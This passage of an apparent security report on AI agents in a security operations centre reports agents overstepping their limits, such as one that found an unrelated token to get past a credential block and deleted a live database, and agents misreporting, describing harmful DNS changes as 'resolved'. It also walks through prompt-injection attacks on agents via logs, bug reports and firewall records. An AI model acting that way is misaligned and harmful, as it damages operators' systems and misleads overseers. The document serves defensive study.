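A third version of the instructions told the agent to execute any fix it identified. In Shah's results for the six texts that tried to make the agent run an outsider's code, five models ran that code more often than under the standard instructions, and Llama ran it less often. Neither Claude model ran it under any instructions. An operator who writes "fix it directly" to save time may therefore make such an attack more likely to succeed.

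### Why detection didn't always prevent dangerous commands

The two Claude models flagged most of the attacks, yet Sonnet 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 31 of its 160 trials and Opus 4.6 did so in 25. None of the dangerous commands Sonnet ran was the one the attacker had planted. Shah attributes this to the model refusing the planted command but continuing to debug with its own commands, which the attacker's text had influenced. For example, the text might have led it to conclude that a permission was missing, and it then changed permissions with a different command.

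A warning in a model's output that an entry looks malicious is only text, so it doesn't block the next tool call unless the surrounding program checks for such warnings and withdraws the tools. In the clearest example, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system.

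The totals for the Claude models are weaker evidence than they appear. Sonnet's 31 dangerous trials could all have been among the 45 attacks it failed to flag. The Gemini case doesn't have this problem, because the detection and the dangerous command occurred in the same trial. Opus ran dangerous commands about as often on records without an attack, so the injected text may not have caused its 25 dangerous trials.

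### How the operator words the task

In a study presented at Black Hat Asia 2026, Nakajima used the same attack throughout and varied the operator's request. The injected text was meant to make an agent report that it had found no threat on a computer that an intruder already controlled. Nakajima tested four models with four requests, 50 times each. The strictest request set out the steps of the investigation and required a report with fixed fields for the verdict, the reasons and the suspicious tasks. The most casual asked for a quick look and a reply of about a sentence.

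With the strict request, the attack never worked on three of the models and worked 12% of the time on the fourth, gpt-oss-120B. With the looser requests, it worked 98% to 100% of the time on qwen3-235B, the model Nakajima used for the demonstrations. On gemini-2.5-flash, the most resistant model, it worked 34% of the time with one loose request but never with the most casual one. That last result suggests that success depends on how the particular wording interacts with the model and the injected text, rather than on casual wording alone.

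These results seem to conflict with Pandey and Bhujang's finding that a fixed output made false authority more effective, but the two setups differed. Pandey and Bhujang applied their restriction after the model had written its answer, while Nakajima told the model from the start to give reasons and name suspicious tasks. Nakajima's strict request also specified what to look for. Any of these differences could explain the improvement, so a team that copies only the output format may not get the same protection.

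Results vary even more across studies of log summaries. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained injected text. Attacks on three production models succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. The attackers' aims included hiding activity, creating false alarms and extracting information. Attacks split across several entries to evade filters that examine one entry at a time succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filters, firmer instructions and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4%.

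Emerging Evaluations Project recorded 362 successful attacks in 2,250 runs on five open models, or 16.1%. A retrieval tool chose which entries the model saw, so an altered entry might never reach it. A low rate can therefore mean that the model resisted the injected text or that it never received it. In the second case, improving the retrieval tool may remove the protection.

### Current models

The newest models resist injected text much better than most of those in the experiments above, though some attacks still succeed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using attacks based on ones the company has found in real products. With five attempts per case, the attack success rates were 2.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are about 2 to 4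 percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar rates is uncertain. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and built the benchmark to find attacks that work on leading models.

Developers publish their own test results, often in a system card, the report on a model's testing that accompanies its release. In *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, Cross (2026) reports OpenAI's October figures, in which the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. Neither figure is for GPT-6.2, so anyone choosing that version needs separate results for it.

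Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% within 15 attempts for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives a rate of 2.8% within 15 attempts for Claude Fable 5, which predates Fable 5.2. It also reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software.

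Opus 5 scored 10.0% on PromptArmor's test, five times its Gray Swan figure, even with fewer attempts. The two tests use different tasks and attacks, so the gap doesn't make either number wrong. Office work, browsing and coding also only roughly resemble a SOC agent's work.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable 5.2's safeguards block a high-risk cybersecurity request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. An agent that examines attack tools might trigger those safeguards, and a test of Fable alone wouldn't cover the model that then took over. On the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. The 5.2 models also expressed suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, which Anthropic acknowledges makes their behaviour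 in real settings harder to predict.

A failed injection can still disrupt the agent's work. The security company Reco found that Fable 5 returned an empty response in 61% of its tests, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8, although their safety scores were nearly the same. Most benchmarks would count an empty response as a successful defence. In a SOC, it could mean nobody investigates the alert, which may be all the attacker wanted. The distributor should count missing verdicts separately from correct ones.

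Percentages from older models therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the rate for a current one. Even the ranking of attacks can go out of date. Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst, built from earlier research, predicted that crude commands would succeed 92% of the time, but the real model's rate was zero. Models can also improve quickly. Digital Applied (2026) cites system-card results for coding agents in which attacks that adapt to the model succeeded 2.09% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.41% on Fable 5.

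The attack methods carry over to current models better than the older percentages do. Current models still receive evidence and instructions as one sequence of text, and a false diagnosis still looks like an answer to the operator's question. The distributor would have to measure how often a November 2026 model accepts a false diagnosis from its telemetry. The older percentages remain relevant to organisations that run older or weaker models. Nakajima concentrated on models that run on an organisation's own machines, because forensic data is often too sensitive to send elsewhere. In PromptArmor's test, attacks succeeded at least 50% of the time against less resistant recent models, and 91.4% of the time against Grok 4.5.

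### What a low rate means under repetition

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With a 0.2% rate, it is still 33%.

For a SOC agent, an attempt is one investigation in which the agent reads the injected text. A burst of 200 web requests may trigger only one investigation and so count as one attempt. If outsiders could trigger, for example, ten investigations a night at the distributor, they would reach 200 attempts in less than three weeks.

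Tests that repeated their attacks show that real attempts are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Opus 4.5. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. The table compares these and the later Opus results with the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

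| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent always fails on one of a hundred equally common alert types and never on the rest. Its average failure rate is 1%, but an attacker who keeps triggering one of the other types will never succeed, and one who triggers the weak type will succeed on the first try. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the success of an attacker who repeats the same attack in the same place,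 and it can underestimate the success of one who changes the wording, field or alert after each failure.

The agent's environment can matter more than the number of attempts. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but with a graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on.

A result of zero also needs careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command exactly in Shah's 160 trials under the standard instructions, but the 95% confidence interval includes true rates of up to 2.3%. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. That upper limit may be too low, because the 160 trials were five repeats of only 32 texts. If a text that fails once tends to fail every time, the result is closer to zero in 32, for which the same method gives an upper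 limit of about 11%. Pasquini and colleagues' run of failed standard injections, three tries at each of ten texts, is compatible with a similarly high rate.

The distributor would need about 3,700 varied trials in a row without a successful attack to bring the upper limit on the success rate down to 0.1%. Even if the true rate were 0.1%, an attacker who targeted ten investigations a night for a year would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming independent attempts.

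## What goes wrong when a mitigation tool is misused

The harm from a successful injection depends on what the agent then does. It might ignore an attack, cut off a healthy system, weaken a defence while repairing something, remove monitoring or evidence, or send goods to the wrong place. People report some of these mistakes within minutes. Mistakes that leave normal-looking records and draw no complaints can do more damage because nobody starts to undo them.

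### Ignoring a real attack

An agent that closes a real alert as a false alarm gives the intruder more time. At the distributor, whoever stole the employee's password could keep reading carriers' messages for as long as the case stayed closed.

As Pandey and Bhujang showed, text in a log can hide an attack from the model that triages it. Agents also miss intrusions when no such text is present. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of ten cloud computers that the researchers had broken into, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. Each model had to reconstruct the intrusion and plan the clean-up, and three other models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4% across detection and planning, and no model found and dealt with everything on any of the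 ten computers.

The models were good at following up what the alerts had already exposed but worse at searching the disk for anything else. On average, they detected 58.8% of the persistence mechanisms, which let an intruder come back after a restart or clean-up. Their plans were also incomplete, usually including the obvious first fix but leaving out much of the rest.

An incomplete clean-up can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the agent removes the program that set off the alert, misses the scheduled task that reinstalls it next week, and closes the case. The intruder still has access, and no open alert remains to prompt an analyst to check the computer.

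At the time, people see only a closed case with a sensible explanation. Afterwards, the distributor can look for two warning signs: a new alert on a computer whose last case the agent closed, and a closing note that repeats the wording of a field that outsiders can write to.

### Cutting off a healthy system

Blocking an address, isolating a computer or disabling an account cuts off a legitimate user just as it would an attacker. An outsider who can steer these tools can cause an outage without breaking into anything. An intruder already inside could use them to lock out responders, for example by getting the agent to disable the on-call analyst's account.

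Nguyen calls this kind of attack "actuator hijacking", after the part of a control system that acts on the physical world, such as the motor that closes a valve. The attacker has no access to the SOC and can only cause activity that a monitored computer logs. Earlier research mostly examined errors in the model's output, such as a wrong label or a misleading summary. Nguyen tested a deployed detection and response system in which a model read the logs and its decisions went straight to the firewall.

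Without defences, the attack led to a harmful action in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the system blocked the network's own gateway, the device that connects its computers to the outside. Blocking a gateway cuts off all the computers behind it at once and may leave a remote administrator unable to reverse the block. With Nguyen's defence switched on, the attack failed in all eight scenarios.

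Eight scenarios on one model and one installation are too few to estimate how often such attacks would work elsewhere, and Nguyen presents the results as a single case study. The results do show that an attack can get all the way from a log entry caused by an outsider to a changed firewall. The gateway case also shows that an action's blast radius, the number of systems, people or shipments it can affect, depends as much on the target as on the tool. A rule that blocks a stranger's address has a small blast radius, but the same rule affects the whole network if it blocks the gateway's address.

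Forged log entries were misleading automatic blockers long before language models. DenyHosts, BlockHosts and Fail2ban are programs that watch a server's login records and block any address with too many failed logins. Cid (2007), in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, warned that an attacker could make all three block any address they chose. The login service copied some of the attacker's text into its log, and the programs then searched the line for an address without checking who had written that part of it. DenyHosts would even accept an entry that stood for every address, so one attacker could shut the entire internet out of the server's login service, including addresses the owner had listed as trusted.

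According to Cid's fuller article, *Log injection*, the Fail2ban and BlockHosts developers quickly patched their programs, while DenyHosts had no official patch yet. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy (2007) replied the next day that he had reported similar attacks the year before, and that letting outsiders' text drive a program with administrator rights was fundamentally unsound. Cid answered that the earlier patches had covered the username, whereas his own attack used a different field.

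In 2007 a programmer could fix each flaw by tightening the pattern the program searched for, but that fix isn't available for a model that reads the whole line instead of searching for a pattern.

A wrong block or isolation is easy to notice because someone loses access, but finding the cause can take longer. The agent's record shows a successful containment, so the analyst may spend the first half hour looking for an attacker. It is quicker to check whether the blocked address or isolated computer belongs to the organisation or one of its suppliers.

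### Weakening a defence while repairing something

Tools that change firewall rules, install software, edit settings or run commands can open a way in for an attacker, who wants the opening to remain after the incident is over. Pasquini and colleagues designed their false database repair to resemble a common, valid one so that it would appeal to both a human engineer and the agent.

Tenet presented an attack of this kind in its Ghostjacking demonstrations at DEF CON on 9 August 2026. An analyst asked an agent to review requests that a Cloudflare firewall had blocked, and one of the records contained the attacker's text. After reading it, the agent changed the company's DNS settings, which tell browsers and mail servers where to find the company, to point to the attacker. SecurityWeek reports that the agent described the issue as resolved. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI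 Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) explains that an attacker could use this to divert a company's web traffic and email. The firewall would keep running, without that traffic passing through it.

The agent needed two permissions for this, one to read the firewall's records and one to change the DNS settings. Tenet's attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, a coding agent which, according to SC Media, was running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In another demonstration, a false alert in Datadog led the agent to run the attacker's code and leak passwords for cloud services.

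These are laboratory tests by a supplier that sells protection against such attacks, and nobody has reported a real company losing its domain this way. Claims about how many companies are exposed vary. Infosecurity Magazine's article opens by calling half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable, but its figures are the shares of those companies that use Cloudflare (42%) or Datadog (48%). A company can use either product without connecting an agent to it with permission to change things. SC Media reports at least 48 organisations with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500.

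Tenet had shown a simpler version in June 2026 under the name Agentjacking. A false bug report led coding agents to run an outsider's code on a developer's computer, with the developer's privileges. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that they did so even when told to ignore it. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026) says that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) refers to more than 100 agents "in controlled testing", but also mentions confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. So at least some of the test code seems to have run on other people's working computers. The code was harmless, but an attacker's code could have copied the passwords and access keys stored there.

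A harmful repair looks successful to the person who asked for it, because the error is gone and the agent has explained what it did. Security software is also unlikely to flag it, because the agent used permissions it really had. The evidence is in the system's configuration, such as a DNS record that points to an unfamiliar domain, a program older than last week's version, or a new firewall exception. Comparing the configuration before and after the repair would reveal these changes, but the agent's report may describe them as the fix.

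### Losing monitoring or evidence

Many agents that maintain IT systems can silence an alert rule, shorten how long a system keeps its logs, delete files, or reinstall a computer. Each has an ordinary use. Silencing a rule that fires 500 times a night makes the alerts that matter easier to notice, and reinstalling a computer is often the surest way to remove an intruder. But silencing a rule also hides any intruder activity it would have detected, and reinstalling a computer before anyone has copied its disk destroys the record of what happened there. Even shutting a computer down clears its working memory, and some malicious programs exist only there. If a company can't establish which files an intruder copied, it may have to tell all its customers that their data could have been taken.

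An agent can also stop the SOC from monitoring its systems without changing or deleting any logs. Addington lists damaging core monitoring and login services among the errors that SOC agents need to avoid, along with isolating a domain controller. If the distributor's agent isolated the server that collects the logs, every later investigation, including the agent's own, would be missing evidence.

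Such a loss of monitoring can stay hidden for a long time if people ask the agent whether monitoring still works. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) tested agents that consult a knowledge graph, a database of how an organisation's systems connect. The researchers added four false entries, including one for a monitoring account whose storage address belonged to the attacker. The agent reported that the account was collecting security events but did not detect that they were going to the attacker. The agent only answered a question and changed nothing, so the test does not show how a loss of monitoring begins.

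Missing telemetry is hard to notice because a screen with no alerts looks the same whether nothing is happening or the data has stopped arriving. One remedy is to have each computer send a small test record every few minutes, and to raise an alert if the records stop arriving at a destination the SOC has checked for itself.

### Holding or misdirecting goods

An attacker who gets the agent to misuse the reroute tool can steal the freight. A wrong reroute is also unusually hard to spot on a tracking screen. If the agent changes the planned destination, the lorry follows the new plan and doesn't trigger an off-route alarm. The first sign may be a customer asking where the delivery is. The distributor should therefore check the destination against the customer's original order, which the agent can't edit, as well as against the current plan.

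An attacker gains less directly from a false hold. The hold might spoil chilled food, lose the distributor a customer, or keep a valuable load overnight in a yard that thieves can reach. It is also likely easier to cause, because holding looks like the cautious choice.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied that weakness in machines. They inserted phrases of one to five tokens that sounded like safety warnings into the audio that a robot's model received. Across four models, the phrases could make robots halt or disrupt their work. The robots were already instructed to stop for warnings, so the attacker didn't have to override their instructions.

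A shipping agent that holds any load it suspects thieves are targeting has the same weakness. Twelve forged warnings before a holiday weekend could leave twelve lorries standing in the yard. Instructing the agent to give warnings less weight would reduce that risk but also make it slower to stop a real theft. Each hold looks justified in the record, so the pattern shows up only in the totals, as an unusual number of holds in one night or many holds based on warnings from the same sender.

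### Wrong actions that no attacker asked for

An agent can cause most of these harms by misjudging ordinary evidence. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) presents a simulator that measures how often agents act against the wrong target. In each simulated incident, an intruder sends a deceptive email, uses a stolen password, moves to other computers, finds data and tries to send it out. The agent has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate computers, block domains or reset accounts. The simulator scores only the agent's actions, not what it writes about them.

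Barnes ran four models through 40 incidents each. Whenever they acted, they identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of incidents.

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a wrong containment | Containment actions that followed a check of trusted evidence | Step of first containment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
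| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

The fourth column shows what Barnes calls the evidence-gated action rate, which counts an action only if the agent had already fetched trusted evidence about the computer, account or domain it acted on. Three of the four models skipped this check more than half the time.

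Sonnet 4.5 waited longest and had the fewest incidents with a mistake, mostly because it acted less often, in only 25 of its 40 incidents. When it did act, it was about as likely as DeepSeek to hit a wrong target as well as the right one. Of those 25 incidents, 18 (72%) included a wrong action, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2.

Barnes also reports a "blast radius", but defines it as the number of wrong containment actions divided by the number of correct ones. It was between 0.42 and 0.44 for all four models, or about four wrong actions for every ten correct ones. This ratio counts blocking an unused website the same as isolating an essential server.

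Every OpenSec scenario contains injected text, so attackers have some influence on the results. Barnes counted an injection violation when the agent used a detail that appeared only in that text, such as a computer's name. The most effective kind of injected text had a violation rate of 15% to 25%, well below the rate of wrong actions. Obeying injected text directly therefore can't easily explain most of the mistakes, though the count would miss subtler effects.

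The results have other limitations. The simulator covers one type of incident, and its instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. No human analysts worked through the same incidents, so nobody knows how many wrong actions people would have taken. All four models now have successors. During development, however, models acted less often when the evidence lacked realistic details about its origin, so a crude test can understate how often an agent will act in real use.

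The overall score is the least useful number for a buyer. Barnes capped the total penalty for wrong actions and did not penalize letting the intruder continue. As a result, DeepSeek scored highest despite taking wrong actions in 65% of its incidents, and Sonnet 4.5, which took wrong actions in the fewest incidents, scored lowest.

Shah's control tests involve no attacker. LogJack includes ten records with realistic errors and no injected text, and each model saw every record five times. Llama 3.3 70B ran dangerous commands in 22 of its 50 trials, or 44%. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 18%, and the other six models in 4% or less. Some of the records described an incident that someone had already resolved and listed the steps taken, to test whether a model would repeat them. The distributor's old tickets contain the same kind of history. No model ran a dangerous command on these ten records when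 instructed to report fixes and not execute them. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns without validating them, so some of the 22 may have been reasonable repairs.

Unclear requests can also lead agents to misuse tools. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 routine maintenance tasks, including silencing a known alert and shortening the storage time for debugging logs. Each task was worded in 32 ways, from exact to vague, and there was no attacker and no approval step. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or changed more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. Most of the wordings left something out on purpose, so the rate for clear requests would be lower. More troubling for a SOC, the agents were barely less willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or live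 system, where a mistake would spread.

Ji and colleagues connect this to a 2026 accident at PocketOS. An agent reportedly working on a test copy of the company's systems deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that depended on them. A security alert can be just as ambiguous. If it refers to a computer called "WH2-LABEL" and the warehouse has an old and a new computer with that name, the agent has to ask which one is meant, check, or guess.

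People in a hurry make similar mistakes. For example, after a run of outages in November 2026, the US director of national intelligence blamed one at the National Security Agency on security patching, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). However, Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) notes that the published explanations differ.

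### The distributor's table of consequences

Before deciding which tools the agent may use alone, the distributor estimates how much harm a wrong call to each would do. The effects of an action can take much longer to undo than the action itself. Suppose the agent isolates the computer that prints one warehouse's shipping labels, which normally produces 200 labels an hour and can manage 250. The computer is offline when the shift starts at 5:00, and by 6:45 someone has found the cause and reconnected it. Reconnecting it took ten minutes, but 350 parcels are now waiting. The warehouse can print only 50 extra labels an hour, so it needs seven hours to catch up. Parcels that miss the midday lorry go out a day late.

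Several rows in the table use the same tool on different targets because a tool's blast radius depends largely on its target. The times are counted from when someone notices the mistake, which may be at the start of the next shift for a wrong isolation, or weeks later for a wrongly closed alert. All the figures are illustrative.

| Wrong action | Blast radius | Reversibility | Time to undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
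| Close a real alert as a false alarm | One computer at first, then whatever the intruder reaches | The case can reopen, but the intruder keeps the head start | 1 minute to reopen; days or weeks to remove the intruder |
| Block a customer's address | One customer, or everyone who shares the address | Full | 5 minutes |
| Block the network's own gateway | All 2,000 computers | Full, but someone has to go to the site | 2 hours |
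| Isolate an office computer | One employee | Full | 10 minutes |
| Isolate a label-printing computer | One warehouse and its customers | The connection returns, but late parcels stay late | 10 minutes, then 7 hours to clear the backlog |
| Isolate a domain controller | Everyone who needs to log in | Full, if an administrator can still get in | 1 hour |
| Disable an employee's account | One employee, or a whole shift if it is the manager's | Full | 15 minutes |
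| Add a firewall rule that lets an outsider in | Every system the rule exposes | The rule is reversible, but stolen data is gone | 5 minutes for the rule; weeks to investigate |
| Add a firewall rule that stops logs reaching storage | Every computer behind the rule | The rule is reversible, but events without a local copy are lost | 5 minutes for the rule; the gap may be permanent |
| Hold a shipment | One customer | The hold is reversible, but the delay isn't | 10 minutes to release; up to a day to deliver |
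| Reroute a shipment before loading | One shipment | Full | 10 minutes |
| Reroute a shipment already on the road | One shipment | Possible until the driver hands it over | 3 hours to bring it back; never, if a thief has it |

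## Limiting the agent's permissions

A permission limit applies even if the model follows an attacker's instructions. If the distributor's agent has no tool that changes DNS settings, no text in a log can make it redirect the company's web traffic. The table of consequences shows where these limits matter most.

Government advice is stricter than most suppliers' marketing. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six agencies from five countries, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Disconnecting computers from the network during an attack is hardly such a task. Two months later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive about using agents in cyber defence, provided that organisations start with lower-risk uses and add permissions gradually.

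### A separate identity and separate credentials

The agent first needs an account of its own. A customer setting up an agent in Microsoft's Security Copilot can choose a dedicated identity or an existing user's account, whose access the agent inherits while it runs. According to the documentation, the dedicated identity is available only for agents that Microsoft built. When an agent uses an analyst's account, the records are harder to interpret because they show the analyst's name for everything the agent does. Disabling the account also locks out the analyst. Microsoft (2026) recommends that each agent have a named owner, a written purpose, and a fast way to cancel its credentials.

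Separate identities can still share a weak point. Compass Security (2026) examined Microsoft's agent identities and found that a parent object, the "blueprint", holds the login credentials, while each identity under it holds permissions. An attacker who steals the blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent under it. An agent that only reads logs should therefore not share a blueprint with one that isolates computers.

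The next step is to use one credential for reading and another for acting. An investigation may need a hundred queries and a single change, so most of the agent's work can run on a read-only credential. The program around the model should hold the acting credential and never show it to the model. If the distributor suspects a problem, it can revoke the acting credential and let the agent keep investigating. Separating the credentials doesn't by itself stop injected text from triggering a change, because the same model may still decide when to call both kinds of tool.

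### Narrow tools and limited targets

An agent with a general command line can do anything its account is allowed to do. The distributor replaces the command line with tools that each do one thing. The isolation tool accepts the name of one computer, and the blocking tool accepts one internet address and rejects ranges. If it accepted ranges, one call could block everyone, as the forged DenyHosts entry did in Cid's example.

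Telling an agent to prefer narrow tools isn't enough if it also has more powerful ones. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could complete it, but three had more power than necessary. The first call to each narrower tool returned a temporary error. The study measured how often each model then used an over-powerful tool before trying all the narrower ones. Six models did so in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did so in less than 10%.

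Agents chose over-powerful tools more often after narrower ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, but in 13 tasks it did so after one narrower tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. Infrastructure tasks had some of the highest rates of over-powerful tool use, including 46.4% for DeepSeek 3.2. Attacks and outages often cause these tool failures, so a SOC agent may turn to its broadest tool when the network is already unstable.

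Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and labelled each tool with its level of privilege. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until every narrower tool had failed once. Adding an instruction to follow least privilege helped more, but even in the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose only from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels are easy to add, but removing the powerful tool is more reliable.

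Each tool also needs limits on what it can target and how long its permission lasts. Microsoft suggests keeping the agent's identity stable and granting extra rights only for the duration of a task. The distributor might issue a credential that allows the agent to block addresses during one case and expires after 30 minutes. Each block could expire after 24 hours unless an analyst extends it. The system that receives the tool call should check the permission every time, because an approval given when the agent started may no longer be valid.

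*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on how much data a tool returns to the model and on what an agent can delegate to another agent. It also recommends measuring how often the limits block legitimate requests. If they block too many, staff may give the agent a broad role to get it working again.

### Caps on disruptive actions

A cap limits the number of times an agent can take a disruptive action within a set period. Suppose the distributor allows five isolations an hour. An error or an attack makes the agent start isolating healthy computers at 2:00, and nobody notices until 6:00. The agent can isolate at most 5 × 4 = 20 of the 2,000 computers, or 1%. At ten minutes each, one person needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to reconnect them. These figures are illustrative, but the maximum number of isolations is always the hourly cap multiplied by the hours until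 someone notices, so halving either one halves the maximum.

The count has to be kept outside the model and include every copy of the agent, since five copies with separate counters could isolate 100 computers in those four hours. It should also use a rolling 60-minute window. If it reset on the hour, the agent could isolate five computers at 2:59 and five more at 3:00.

Attackers can exploit a cap. An outsider who can trigger alerts might get the agent to use up its five isolations on healthy computers, then move to a sixth that the agent can no longer isolate. A real outbreak could also spread to more computers than the cap allows the agent to isolate. When the agent reaches its cap, the system should therefore refuse the next call and page an analyst.

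Limiting the number of isolations doesn't by itself protect the distributor's three essential servers: the domain controller, the log collector and the server that runs the warehouse software. An attacker would target them deliberately, and isolating all three would use only three of the five isolations allowed in the first hour. If the agent instead picked 20 of the 2,000 computers at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the three would be about 3%. The distributor therefore has to leave these servers off the isolation tool's list of permitted targets.

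The label-printing computers need a different rule. Each of the three warehouses has one, so even if the agent could isolate only one an hour, it could stop all three warehouses within about two hours. The distributor lets the agent isolate one of these computers and doesn't let it isolate another until someone has reconnected the first.

### The agent's own permissions, rules and logs

An agent that can change its own permissions can remove the limits set on it. The six agencies advise organisations to prevent agents from changing their own privileges and to give agents no write access to logs. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, an organisation uses an agent to install updates. An employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its broad write access allows it to.

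Indirect routes are easier to overlook. An agent that can reset an administrator's password could log in as that administrator and change its own permissions. An agent that can edit any firewall rule could cut the connection that carries its activity log to storage. The distributor therefore gives its agent no general access to firewall rules and only lets it add addresses to a separate block list.

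The distributor ends up with the following illustrative limits. They set the most the agent could do, and the company can still require a person's approval for actions within them.

| Tool | Permitted targets | Further limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolate a computer | Office and label-printing computers, never the three essential servers | Five an hour in total; one label-printing computer at a time |
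| Block an address | One outside address per call, never a customer's or supplier's | Expires after 24 hours |
| Disable an account | Ordinary staff, never administrators or security analysts | Three an hour |
| Change a firewall rule | None | Tool removed |
| Hold a shipment | Shipments still in a warehouse | Four a night |
| Reroute a shipment | Shipments not yet loaded, and only to an address on the original order | Two a night |

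### How agents get more access than they need

Agents often inherit excess permissions from the person using them. In December 2025, a disruption affected Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track spending, in one of 39 regions. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that a source told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. Amazon blames a misconfigured role and argues that the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It told The Stack that the engineer using Kiro, its coding agent, had a role with "broader permissions than expected". Both accounts involve excess permissions, though they differ on whether AI was to blame. Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to production systems.

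Agents can also get excess permissions from broad access tokens, which are strings that work like passwords for programs. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent in the PocketOS accident ran into a credential problem, searched the company's code for a way around it, and found a token in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but the hosting company's tokens all carried blanket permissions that could not be narrowed, so the agent could use it to delete live data. Limiting the agent's official credential would not have helped while the agent could read a more powerful one.

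Employees also connect outside tools for convenience. The Hacker News (2026) reports that at least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up for Context.ai's AI office suite with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a Context.ai customer. An attacker later used a stolen token from Context.ai to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel warns that the tool's compromise may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations (Help Net Security, *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*, 2026).

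Other permissions accumulate slowly. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a role with broad read access, later wants it to fix the problems it finds, and adds more write access than the fixes require. The agent works, so nobody redesigns the role.

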